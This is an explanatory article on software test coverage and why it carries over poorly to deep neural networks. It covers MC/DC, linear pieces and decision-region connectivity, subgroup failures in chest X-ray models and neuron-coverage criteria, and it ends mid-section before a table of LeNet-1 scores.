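# Test coverage for deep neural networks and the reverse engineering it would require

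## How software coverage works and what a classifier network computes

Test coverage measures how much of a program a set of tests has exercised. It is usually a percentage. A tester lists parts of the program, runs the tests, and calculates the share of those parts that at least one test reached. A coverage criterion defines which parts to list and how to score coverage. Research on these criteria goes back to the 1970s, and civil aviation regulators expect developers to report coverage figures.

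A deep neural network is also a program, but its rules for turning an input into an answer come from training rather than from a programmer. Training adjusts a large collection of numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples. Testers would like to know which kinds of behaviour their tests have tried, but they have no agreed list of parts to check. Drawing one up may take reverse engineering, which means working out from the numbers inside a network what it computes and on which inputs. How well the idea of coverage carries over to networks depends on what it achieves for ordinary code and on what happens when a network's code runs.

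### Three criteria on one small program

Statement coverage is the simplest criterion: every statement must run at least once. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, show its weakness with a program of two lines:

```
if x > 1 and y == 0 then z := z / x
if z == 2 or y > 1 then z := z + 1
```

A single test with x = 2, y = 0 and z = 4 runs both assignments, so statement coverage is complete. If the programmer had mistakenly typed "or" for "and" in the first line, the test would still end with z = 3 and miss the error.

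Branch coverage is stricter than statement coverage because it requires each "if" condition to be true in some test and false in another. Zhu, Hall and May define both criteria in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* using a flow graph, a diagram whose nodes are blocks of statements and whose arrows are the possible jumps between them. Statement coverage requires tests to visit every node, and branch coverage requires them to follow every arrow. A second test with x = 0, y = 1 and z = 0 makes both "if" conditions false and completes branch coverage of the mistyped program. It still does not expose the error, because z also stays at 0 in the correct version.

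Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) concerns the logic inside each "if". A condition is a true-or-false expression with no "and" or "or" in it, such as x > 1. A decision is the whole expression, made up of one or more conditions. MC/DC includes everything that branch coverage requires, and its tests must also show that each condition can change the decision's outcome while the other conditions stay fixed. For the mistyped "x > 1 or y == 0", this takes one test where only the left condition holds, one where only the right condition holds, and one where neither does. In the test x = 2, y = 1, z = 4, only the left condition holds. The correct program returns 4 and the mistyped program returns 3, so the test reveals the mistake.

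MC/DC is attractive because it needs only about n + 1 tests for a decision with n inputs, whereas trying every combination needs 2ⁿ. For n = 36, that is 37 tests against roughly 69 billion, which would take almost 22 years at a hundred tests a second. Decisions of that size are rare but do occur. Hayhurst and colleagues report that, of some 20,000 logical expressions in the software of five airborne units, about four-fifths had a single condition and two had 36 or more.

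Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, grades software by how much harm its misbehaviour could do. It requires MC/DC at Level A, where the consequences could be catastrophic, decision coverage at Level B, and only statement coverage at Level C. Decision coverage is closely related to branch coverage but also counts true-or-false expressions outside any "if". A circular from the US regulator, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), treats the standard as an acceptable means of showing compliance, though not the only one. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* describes an industry survey in which many respondents called the MC/DC requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant.

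Aviation testers write their tests from the requirements, the list of things the software should do. Such tests can establish that the intended functions work, but they may never run code that no requirement calls for, and that code may do something nobody intended. Testers measure coverage to find this code. Developers are not supposed to write a test from the code just to raise the coverage score, because such a test would assume that the program's existing behaviour is correct.

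*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), an early work on testing neural networks, makes the same point with a toy program. The program behaves correctly on every input except the number 0xdeadbeef (hexadecimal for 3,735,928,559), which sends it down a faulty branch. If the input is a 32-bit integer, a random test has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of hitting that value, and a million random tests have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of finding the fault. Yet after the first test, a coverage report lists the branch as never run. The tester can then read the branch's condition and enter the number, even without suspecting a fault.

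### From coverage to confidence

Finding untested code is one use of coverage. People also use it to argue that a well-covered program which passes its tests is probably sound, and that argument needs premises. Testers cannot avoid it by trying everything: lecture notes from the University of Washington point out that a function of three whole numbers between 1 and 10,000 already has a trillion possible inputs. Set out in full, the argument runs:

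1. The input domain, meaning all the inputs the program could receive, divides into finitely many parts that a tester can list.
2. Within each part the program handles either every input correctly or none of them. This is the homogeneity premise.
3. A tester can tell which part each test falls in.

Therefore a passed test in every part supports the program's correctness on the whole domain.

None of this holds exactly, even for ordinary software. Under statement coverage, for example, a "part" is the set of inputs that run a given statement, and Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, observe that these sets overlap because every input runs the first statement. Grouping inputs by their entire path through the program gives parts that do not overlap, but loops can make the list of parts infinite. Zhu and colleagues give the example of Euclid's method for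 the greatest common divisor, written as repeated subtraction. Given the pair (n, 1), it runs its loop n times, so each n has its own path. The list also depends on conventions. In the programming language Rust, a single pattern can hide several comparisons that the wording of DO-178C does not count as decisions, and Zaeske, Albini and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust*, argue that testers should count them anyway.

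Homogeneity is the weakest of the three premises. The statement y := 100 / (x − 7) works for every x except 7, and one test at x = 3 covers it. Full MC/DC does not guarantee homogeneity either. The three tests described above give the same results for "A or B" as for "exactly one of A and B", and only a test with both true could distinguish them. Hamlet and Taylor consider a perfect division, which sorts inputs by both the output the specification demands and the output the program gives. Every part is then homogeneous, and one passed test in each non-empty part would prove the program correct. But a tester who knew which of the "wrong output" parts were empty would already know whether the program was correct and would not need the tests. In practice parts are mixed, and one large mixed part is enough to invalidate the inference from passed tests to correctness. Their simulations suggest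 that dividing up the domain helps mainly when it directs tests towards regions where failures (inputs that produce wrong outputs) are likely, and much less because the parts are nearly homogeneous.

In ordinary software, testers can nearly tell where a test falls. A tool inserts counters into the code and records which statements ran. But a compiler may turn one source statement into several machine instructions, so coverage of the source can differ from coverage of what the processor executes. Also, when a statement never runs, the tester may not know whether the right test is missing or no input could ever reach it. Zhu and colleagues note that this question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it for all programs.

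A fault can survive years of heavy testing. InfoQ's *AI-Enabled Security Researchers Discover How a Crafted Video Can Provide Attackers Access* (2026) describes a critical flaw that had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, for sixteen years. The flaw was therefore present while Google (2014) spent more than two years running altered media files through FFmpeg on up to 2,000 processor cores, using sample files that improved code coverage. Those tests may never have run the faulty lines, or they may have run them only with harmless values. A coverage report can reveal lines that were never run, but it doesn't distinguish a faulty line that ran with harmless values from a correct one.

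Coverage is therefore much more reliable for finding gaps in the tests than for showing that the tests are sufficient, because a full score is meaningful only to the extent that the homogeneity premise holds.

### What a classifier network computes

A classifier takes an input, say the pixel values of an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. In a neural network the work falls to many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products together with a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit,

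$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z),$$

which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Neurons stand in layers, each layer taking the outputs of the one before. With the weights of layer i in a table $W_i$ and its biases in a list $b_i$, the outputs of the first two layers are

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(W_2 h_1 + b_2),$$

and so on through the hidden layers, those between input and output. The last layer usually omits the ReLU and yields one number per class, the class score. The classifier returns the class with the highest score.

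A network small enough to work by hand has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes, A and B:

- hidden neurons: p = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and q = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- class scores: A = 2p − q and B = q + 1

For the input (2, 1), the hidden neurons give p = 2 and q = 1, and the scores are 3 and 2, so the answer is A. For (2, −1), they give p = 0 and q = 3, and the scores are −3 and 4, so the answer is B.

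The decision region of a class is the set of all inputs to which the classifier gives that class. In symbols, with $s_c(x)$ for the score of class c (and leaving ties aside),

$$R_c = \{x : s_c(x) > s_j(x) \text{ for every other class } j\}.$$

Here A wins whenever p − q is greater than ½. Where x₁ is at most x₂, q is zero and the inequality reduces to x₁ + x₂ > 1.5. Where x₁ is larger, it reduces to x₂ > 0.75. The decision region of A is a wedge with its corner at (0.75, 0.75), and its edge bends where the neuron q switches on. On either side of that bend the network is a single linear function, and such linear pieces matter a great deal in larger networks. Twelve numbers, eight weights and four biases, determine the whole shape. Anyone can draw the region when there are two inputs, but nobody can when the inputs are the 784 pixels of a small image of a digit, and the definition of $R_c$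 does not show what the region looks like.

### Why running every line tells a tester little

The code that runs such a classifier fits in four lines, whatever the network has learned:

```
h := x
for each hidden layer: h := max(0, W·h + b)
scores := W_last·h + b_last
return the class with the highest score
```

Every input runs all four lines, and the loop runs once per layer. A strict coverage tool might count max(0, z) as a branch, but all the neurons share that line, so a single test that leaves one neuron above zero and another below it covers both outcomes for the entire network. W and b hold what the network has learned, but a coverage tool treats them as data.

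A network can have the same 0xdeadbeef fault as the toy program. Let k be that number, and suppose the network has three hidden neurons, ReLU(x − k + 1), ReLU(x − k) and ReLU(x − k − 1). The first minus twice the second plus the third equals 1 when x = k and 0 at every other whole number. If this sum is the score of the class "misbehave" and the score of "behave" is fixed at ½, the network goes wrong on exactly one whole-number input, as the program did. But the network has no branch that a test could leave unexecuted, so a coverage report shows 100% after any test, and the tester has no condition to read.

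Pei and colleagues measured the effect in 2017 on fifteen networks built to recognise digits and photographs, steer cars, and detect malicious PDF files and Android apps. Ten randomly picked inputs were enough to run every line of the Python code for all fifteen networks, and one input was enough for most of them. The networks still had many faults. From 2,000 starting inputs, the DeepXplore tool produced at least 789 inputs per network on which models built for the same job disagreed. One driving network correctly steered left on an image of a road, but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

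Since then models have grown much larger, but their code can still be short. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy fitted everything needed to train and run a small GPT, the kind of network behind chatbots, into the 200 lines of plain Python that make up *microgpt*. He remarked that "everything else is just efficiency". *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues) concludes that MC/DC does not fit neural networks, and asks what perfect coverage of the code could reveal about how a network responds to rare inputs. Researchers have therefore proposed criteria that measure coverage of something other than code, usually neuron activity. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on this kind of testing.

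A trained network's code alone gives its input domain just one part, so a tester can list that part and knows without any tool that every test falls in it. Under the homogeneity premise, the network would then be right on every input or wrong on every input. The premise fails for the smallest digit classifier that Pei and colleagues tested, which was right on 98.33% of its test images.

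## Why separate sets of inputs can receive the same class

A classifier sorts an enormous number of possible inputs into a few classes, so each class includes inputs that have little in common. Testers worry that these inputs form separate sets, and that a passed test in one set is no evidence about the others. How far the worry is justified depends on what "separate" means. First, the network may apply a different linear formula to each set. Practically every ReLU network uses different formulas for different inputs. Second, there may be a gap between the sets, so that no gradual change leads from one to the other without leaving the class. Such gaps are possible in theory, but experiments on image classifiers have failed to find any. Third, the sets may be different kinds of thing to a person, like photographs and pencil sketches of a cat. Classes that include different kinds of input are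 common, and researchers have measured how much worse a model can do on one kind than on another.

### A network with one input

One input and three hidden neurons are enough to show how a class can come apart:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-1) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-2) - 0.5$$

The network outputs A when f(x) is positive and B otherwise. Its neurons switch on at x = 0, x = 1 and x = 2, and the slope of f changes at each of these points.

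| Range of x | Neurons that are on | f(x) | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | none | −0.5 | B |
| 0 to 1 | first | x − 0.5 | B up to 0.5, then A |
| 1 to 2 | first and second | 1.5 − x | A up to 1.5, then B |
| above 2 | all three | x − 2.5 | B up to 2.5, then A |

So f rises, falls and rises again. Inputs between 0.5 and 1.5 and above 2.5 receive class A, while those between 1.5 and 2.5 receive class B. Suppose the right answer is A only between 0.5 and 1.5. Every input above 2.5 is then misclassified, but a tester who tried a hundred values between 0 and 2 would see a hundred correct answers. The tester could not detect these errors from the score either, since f equals 0.5 both at x = 1, where A is right, and at x = 3, where A is wrong.

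### Linear pieces

An input's activation pattern is which neurons are on and which are off when the network processes it. A linear piece is a set of inputs that share one activation pattern. Each row of the table above describes one linear piece. Three neurons could form eight patterns, but only four occur here, because the second neuron is on only when the first is, and the third is on only when the second is.

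ReLU is the only part of the network that is not linear, and within a piece it amounts to multiplying each layer's totals by a fixed matrix. Let $D_i$ be the matrix for layer i, with a 1 on its diagonal for each neuron that is on, a 0 for each that is off, and zeros everywhere else. The first two layers then become

$$h_1 = D_1(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad h_2 = D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1\, x + D_2(W_2 D_1 b_1 + b_2).$$

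The second expression is one fixed matrix times x, plus one fixed list of constants. Further layers multiply out in the same way, so every class score is a linear function of the input, plus a constant, as long as the pattern stays the same.

Each linear piece is a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon with no dents, though it may extend to infinity. A neuron in the first layer is on where a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds some number, which is one side of a flat boundary (a line if there are two inputs, a plane if there are three). While the first layer's pattern is fixed, $h_1$ is linear in x, so a neuron in the second layer also has a flat boundary there. A linear piece is the set of points on the correct side of all these boundaries. The network assigns class c where its score is higher than every other class's score, and on a single piece each of those comparisons adds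 one more flat boundary, leaving a smaller polytope. A decision region is therefore a union of polytopes, with at most one for each activation pattern.

This argument does not depend on training or data, so the separation into linear pieces follows from the construction of the network. Pieces with the same class can still be adjacent. In the toy network, the class A interval from 0.5 to 1.5 is split into two polytopes by the break at x = 1, so class A consists of three polytopes but only two intervals. In the two-input network of the previous section, the line where x₁ equals x₂ divides the wedge of class A into two polytopes that share an edge.

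Linear pieces are exact, but they are not very informative parts for a tester to list. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* that the definition of a linear piece ignores the output label. The piece between 0 and 1 contains inputs of both classes. The homogeneity premise still fails within the part of that piece where the network answers A. If the right answer changes from B to A at 0.7, the network is wrong at 0.6 and right at 0.9, although the same formula produces both answers. Real networks also have far too many pieces to try them all.

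### When a decision region must be connected

Two points in a decision region belong to the same connected component if a path can link them without changing class. The toy network has two components for A and two for B. Do larger networks also have multiple components per class?

Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, proved that some networks cannot do it. Their main theorem has three conditions:

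- No hidden layer has more neurons than the layer before it, and the first has no more neurons than there are inputs. In symbols, $d \ge n_1 \ge n_2 \ge \dots \ge n_{L-1}$, with d inputs and $n_i$ neurons in hidden layer i.
- The activation function is continuous and strictly increasing, and its outputs range over all real numbers.
- The weight matrix of each hidden layer has full rank, which here means that no neuron's weights are a weighted sum of the weights of other neurons in its layer.

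Every decision region is then connected. For networks with one hidden layer, a second theorem drops the requirement that the outputs range over all real numbers. The rank condition is mild because training noise makes an exact weighted sum very unlikely.

The proof works backwards from the output. The outputs of the last hidden layer that lead to a given class are those that satisfy a few linear inequalities, and such a set is always in one piece. Going back through a strictly increasing, continuous activation function can change the set's shape but does not split it. Going back through a linear layer with no more outputs than inputs does not split it either, because each output comes from a single input point or a flat sheet of them. Repeating these steps back to the network's inputs shows that the inputs assigned to that class also form one piece.

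The argument fails for a layer with more outputs than inputs, because its outputs cover only a thin slice of the output space. In the toy network, for example, the outputs of the three neurons trace a bent curve through three-dimensional space as x increases. The network assigns class A to points on one side of a plane, and the curve crosses that plane three times, at x = 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5.

The toy network violates two of the conditions because it has three neurons for one input, and ReLU is flat for negative totals rather than strictly increasing. Its width alone is enough to make the theorem inapplicable. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative totals by a small number instead of replacing them with zero, meets the condition on activation functions. With leaky ReLU and a multiplier of 0.1, the network still assigns A to two intervals, from 0.7 to 1.375 and above 2.5.

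ReLU alone can also split a class into separate regions. Nguyen and colleagues constructed a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two ReLU neurons each, and two classes. It satisfies the conditions on width and rank, yet one class has a component where x₂ is below 1 and another where x₂ is above 4, with only the other class in between. Another of their counterexamples uses leaky ReLU, with one neuron in the first hidden layer and two in the second. Neither layer is wider than the input, but the second is wider than the first, and the network assigns the same class when x₁ + x₂ is above 2 and when it is below −4.

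Many practical image classifiers do not meet these conditions. ResNet-50, a standard model, uses ReLU, and its first layer turns 150,528 input numbers into 802,816. The theorem does not rule out gaps in such a network's decision regions, but it does not show that they exist either, so experiments are needed to find out.

### Looking for gaps in image classifiers

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, searched for gaps in CaffeNet, an early network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. They took two images to which the network gave the same class and tried to build a path between them:

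1. Blend the two images gradually, which amounts to drawing a straight line between them, and check the class at sampled points.
2. If the line leaves the class, take the midpoint and, if it has the wrong class, make the smallest change that brings it back.
3. Repeat the procedure on each half until every sampled point has the right class.

The experiment used 1,000 pairs of images in each of three set-ups. The first paired two ordinary photographs of the same class. The second paired a photograph with an adversarial image, which is an image of something else with a small calculated change that makes the network assign it the photograph's class. The third paired a photograph with random noise altered in the same way. In every pair, a path that stayed within the class connected the two images. The regions were not convex, however. A random blend of two photographs kept their class about 80%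 of the time, but blends of five or more usually did not.

The result is less surprising than the toy network suggests, because with a single input, a path between two intervals must cross everything between them. If the toy network has a second input, y, and ReLU(y) is added to f, the line y = 0 still has two intervals of A with B in between. But the original f never falls below −0.5, so the class is now A wherever y is above 0.5. A path can therefore go from (1, 0) up to (1, 1), across to (3, 1) and down to (3, 0) without leaving A. One extra input is enough to connect the two intervals, and a photograph has many thousands of inputs.

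Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, suspect that this is mostly due to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. They conjecture that in an untrained network, almost any two inputs with similar outputs become connected as the number of input dimensions grows. They borrow from percolation theory, which studies when open cells in a grid link up into a route across it. They divide the input space into tiny cubes and group the cubes by output. In higher dimensions, each cube has more neighbours, and so more ways to link up with others in its group. Their argument is a proof sketch that treats the cubes as independent, although nearby inputs tend to have similar outputs. They think this makes the sketch underestimate the connections. Their experiments are consistent with the conjecture. They found a path in every case they tried, including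 one between two synthetic inputs to an untrained network.

Li and colleagues counted how many stretches of constant class lie on the straight line between two random training images. For ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the average was about 3.3. Nine in ten random pairs belong to different classes and so have at least two stretches between them, which puts the lowest possible average near 1.9 if the network labels its training images correctly. Many lines therefore cross more stretches than the minimum. The regions can still be connected, just as the two intervals on the line y = 0 can be connected by a detour through larger values of y. Across different training settings, the count's correlation with the gap between training and test error was 0.98 for each of three architectures.

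*Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2026) reports the most thorough search so far. A region can be connected and still have a hole, as a ring does. To look for holes, Swaminathan and Akgün took four images with the same predicted class and joined them into a loop, using the path-building method of Fawzi and colleagues. They tried to fill the loop with a surface on which every point is an image of that class. A program covered the loop with four-sided patches and checked the class on a grid of points in each patch. When a patch failed, the program divided it into four and moved any new corner that had the wrong class back into the right one. A patch also passed if its corners all had the right class and differed by no more than half a grey level per pixel (on a scale of 255), after some averaging. If patches were still failing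 after 14 rounds of division, they counted the loop as unresolved.

The experiment covered one loop for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in each of six trained models: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, ConvNeXt-Tiny, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. The program filled all 6,000 loops. Depending on the model, between 6.5% and 41.5% of loops passed without division. For DenseNet-121, the average surface ended up with more than 24,000 patches.

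Swaminathan and Akgün also trained two small networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and compared them with two untrained networks. An untrained network gives nearly every image the same class, so they first adjusted the untrained networks by subtracting each class's average score over the test images from its score. The program filled all 2,000 loops in the trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in the adjusted untrained ones. Its failure to fill the other 643 does not prove that they surround holes. The adjustment also changes the classifier, so training may not be the only cause of the difference.

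All of these experiments check a finite number of points, so they could miss inputs of a different class between those points. Swaminathan and Akgün ran their program on an artificial region with a hole of known size. It correctly left the loop unresolved when the hole's radius was at least half a grey level, but it missed holes half that size or smaller. When they rechecked two finished surfaces at more closely spaced points, 6 of 8,450 points had the wrong class.

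Sampling the endpoints is a bigger limitation. A path between two images shows that those two are connected, but not whether the class has a separate component containing none of the sampled images. In the previous section's network that misbehaves only at 0xdeadbeef, the "misbehave" class occupies an interval only one unit wide. Random pairs would miss a similarly small, separate region in an image classifier, however many were tested. The 1,000 successes are still evidence that unconnected pairs are rare, since a run that long would have had only about a 4% chance if one pair in 300 had been unconnected.

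This is good evidence that a trained image classifier does not split each class into many sizeable, separate regions of inputs, but it does not rule out small or rare ones. The ImageNet models in these studies also date from 2022 or earlier and are small by current standards.

### Different kinds of input under one label

A region without gaps can still contain inputs that a person would never group together, and a model may recognise them by different cues. Phillip Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gives an example in IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe*. Engineers teach a car to avoid pedestrians by having people in orange safety shirts stand around it. The car may learn to recognise arms and legs, or orange shirts, and tests with the same people would not show which. The article also mentions a network at Google that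 could identify dumbbells only when an arm was attached.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a network that is used to detect 14 conditions in chest X-rays. One of them is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the chest. Doctors usually treat it by inserting a drain, a tube that is visible on the X-ray. The label "pneumothorax" therefore covers both images of patients with a drain, who are already receiving treatment, and images of patients without one, who may be in danger.

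A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The team then labelled every pneumothorax image in the test set by whether it showed a drain, and calculated the AUC for each group. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random image with the condition above a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The network reached 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without. The overall figure was 0.87, because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had drains. A hospital that saw only the overall figure would overestimate the network's performance on patients without drains, who most needed a diagnosis.

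Subtypes can also differ in how hard they are to see. In the same study, a network for detecting hip fractures found 98.1% of them overall, but only 91.1% of those in the cervical region of the bone and 90.0% of subtle ones. Cervical fractures were 13% of the total but accounted for roughly seven of the twelve misses.

Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, tested eight newer, large pretrained image models and concluded that they still use chest tubes as a shortcut for pneumothorax. In the data, about 74% of the pneumothorax images showed a tube, against 11% of the others. A rule that looked only for a tube would have been right on 81% of the images.

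The size of the effect and the quality of the measurements vary. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, attached simple classifiers to MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical reports. They found an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than in 2019. But another model had labeled the healthy images for drains, and when the team inspected five images, three marked "no drain" contained one. The comparison depends on those labels, so the true gap is uncertain.

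Some differences between X-rays are hard to name even after someone has noticed them, unlike the presence of a chest drain. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) grouped X-rays by how much fine and coarse detail they contain, without using medical labels. Classification performance varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same sizes, in some cases nearly twice as much. Neither the visible content of the images nor the patients' demographics readily explained the differences. A radiologist listing the kinds of chest X-ray would probably not think of these groups.

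Even familiar subgroups can be hard to check, because hospitals often do not share a patient's age or the type of camera along with the image. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods when such information is missing. One existing method averaged 71.9% accuracy across classes of skin lesion but only 39.1% on its worst subgroup. On photographs of the eye, it averaged 84.6%, and 66.9% on its worst subgroup.

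Images of different kinds may still lie in the same connected component. The path-building experiments used everyday photographs, so they don't show whether pneumothorax images with and without drains lie in one component. If they do, a path between them might begin by blending two X-rays into an image with overlapping ribcages and a half-transparent tube, which no X-ray machine would produce. Swaminathan and Akgün note that the images on their surfaces need not look natural, or even keep their pixel values within the normal range. The toy network with two inputs would be similar if only points with y = 0 occurred in practice. The detour through y = 1 connects the region, but the realistic inputs in it would still lie in two separate intervals.

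### Why a connected region still needs many tests

Even if each class has a single connected region, as the experiments suggest, a few passed tests in that region don't show that the network is correct throughout it. That conclusion also requires the homogeneity premise, which does not follow from connectedness. The correct answer can change anywhere along a path inside a decision region, even though the network's answer stays constant.

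The path-building experiments give direct evidence that a network can classify some inputs in a connected region correctly and others incorrectly. Two-thirds of the pairs that Fawzi and colleagues connected had an adversarial image or altered noise at one end, and those images belong to the region only because the network is wrong about them. Vrabel and colleagues altered a photograph of a revolver until GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, labelled it a golf ball, and then connected it to a real photograph of a golf ball. A tester who checked the real golf ball would see a correct answer, even though the network misclassifies the altered revolver in the same region.

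Sometimes the inputs that connect two sets are misclassified. Nguyen and colleagues rotated one handwritten digit 1 to make two classes, an upright class of images within 5 degrees of the original and a leaning class of images rotated by 15 to 20 degrees in either direction. The near-upright digits lie between the left-leaning and right-leaning ones, so the leaning class has two separate parts. But the network had 784 leaky ReLU neurons for its 784 input pixels, so by the theorem its region for the leaning class had to be connected. The network classified all its training images correctly, but it also classified every image on a path from a left-leaning digit to a right-leaning one as leaning with high confidence, including images that looked upright. A network with a disconnected region for the leaning class could have been more accurate.

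The shape of a region can reveal differences that a test for connectedness misses. Vrabel and colleagues measured the network's loss along straight lines between images. The loss is zero when the network gives the class a probability of 1, and it rises as that probability falls. The median peak loss was 1.79 between two real images of a class and 5.99 between a real image and an adversarial one. They used this difference to detect some kinds of attack quite reliably. Both types of pair were connected, so checking only whether a path existed would not have distinguished them.

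Testing within one class's region also cannot reveal inputs that the network wrongly assigns to another class. When a network misses a pneumothorax, it labels the image "no pneumothorax", so no test drawn from the "pneumothorax" region can reveal the mistake. The missed cases are in the "no pneumothorax" region, among many images of healthy patients that the network labels correctly.

A coverage criterion based on connected components would therefore be very easy to satisfy. If each ImageNet class has one component, the revolver and the golf ball would count as the same part, and a thousand photographs, one for each class the network can give, would score 100%.

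## Coverage counted on neurons

A list with one part per class is too short to guide a tester, so most researchers have counted neurons instead. Neurons are numerous, and a program can record their outputs as the network runs. Researchers have proposed at least a dozen criteria based on neurons. The toy network with one input is small enough to score on them by hand. Its three neurons switch on at x = 0, 1 and 2. It outputs A between 0.5 and 1.5 and above 2.5, and B elsewhere. As before, suppose A is right only between 0.5 and 1.5, so all the failures lie above 2.5.

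### Neurons that switch on

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test switches on above a threshold t. For a test set T and a set of neurons N,

$$\text{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n, x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}.$$

The reasoning behind neuron coverage is that each neuron tends to pick up its own feature of the input, so a test that activates new neurons exercises new rules. In LeNet-5, a digit classifier with 268 neurons, each image activated roughly 84 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared about 74 active neurons, and two images of different digits shared about 46.

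Their motivating example is less convincing. A network that tells cars from faces has one neuron for noses and one for the colour red, and it mistakes a clown for a car. Ordinary tests would miss this because red noses are rare. But the mistake happens only when both neurons are on at once, and neuron coverage counts them separately. A pale face would activate the nose neuron and a red car the colour neuron, so those two images would cover both neurons without exposing the mistake.

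In the toy network, the test x = 3 gives neuron outputs of 3, 2 and 1, so neuron coverage is 100% with a threshold of 0. The test x = 2.2 also activates all three neurons, and the network correctly answers B. A tester who stopped there would have full coverage and no failures without having tested class A.

Full coverage can take little computation on a real network too. On LeNet-1, which has 52 neurons, the DeepXplore tool started from nine images and took 6.6 seconds to generate inputs that covered every neuron outside the fully connected layers, where each neuron receives every output of the previous layer. Yet at a threshold of 0.75, all 10,000 images of the standard test set covered only 57.7% of LeNet-1's neurons.

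Some of the neurons that tests miss may be impossible to cover. When layers have different output ranges, Pei and colleagues rescale each layer so that its lowest output becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. In the toy network, the outputs at x = 3 change from 3, 2 and 1 to 1, 0.5 and 0. The last neuron's output is never higher than the other two, so no test can cover it after rescaling. The middle neuron's rescaled output never exceeds 0.5. At a threshold of 0.75, the network's coverage therefore cannot exceed 33%.

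The score also depends on what counts as a neuron. In image classifiers, many units share one small set of weights, which the network applies at every position in the image. DeepTest, a tool for testing driving networks (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2018), treats each such group of units as one neuron, which is on if the group's average output exceeds 0.2. If a group covers nine positions and outputs 0.9 at one and 0 at the others, its average is 0.1, so it counts as off even though it responded strongly to something in the image. Papers also count neurons differently. Pei and colleagues count 94,059 in ResNet-50, while *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2023) counts 27,560.

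Tian and colleagues state the premise behind such scores more openly than most. They assume that the network behaves similarly on inputs with similar neuron coverage, so they treat those inputs as one equivalence class and aim to pick one sample from each class. This is close to the homogeneity premise. Read literally, it puts two images in the same class if they switch on the same percentage of neurons, even when they have no active neuron in common. A more generous reading would require them to switch on the same neurons. But x = 2.2 and x = 3 switch on the same neurons, and the network is right about one and wrong about the other. Tian and colleagues did find that changes in neuron coverage correlate with changes in a car's steering angle, but that finding is much weaker than the premise they need.

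### Ranges and extremes

A neuron that is on can output a little or a lot, and neuron coverage ignores the difference. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, first run the training data through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest output. They then define several criteria:

- **k-multisection coverage** divides each neuron's range into k equal sections. The score is the number of sections that the tests reach, across all neurons, divided by k × |N|.
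- **Boundary coverage** counts outputs outside the range. Each neuron has two such regions, one below its lowest training output and one above its highest, so the score is the number reached divided by 2 × |N|.
- **Strong activation coverage** counts only the upper regions and divides by |N|.
- **Top-k coverage** is the share of neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer for at least one test.

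Suppose the toy network's training inputs ran from −1 to 2.4. The neurons' ranges are then 0 to 2.4, 0 to 1.4 and 0 to 0.4. With k = 2, the tests −1 and 2.3 reach both halves of all three ranges, and both tests belong to class B. A larger k requires tests to be spread more evenly over the training range, but it never requires one beyond 2.4, so the tests can reach full coverage without triggering the failures.

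The criteria for extreme outputs don't guarantee a test there either. At x = 2.45, every neuron exceeds its training maximum, so strong activation coverage is 100%, but the network still correctly outputs B. The same test gives 50% boundary coverage, which is the maximum because a ReLU output cannot fall below zero. Top-1 coverage cannot exceed 33% because the neuron that switches on first always has the highest output. Top-3 coverage is 100% after any test.

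Depending on the criterion, the same test set can look thorough or sparse. The scores below are for the 10,000 standard test images on LeNet-1. The first is from Pei and colleagues, and the others are from Ma and colleagues.

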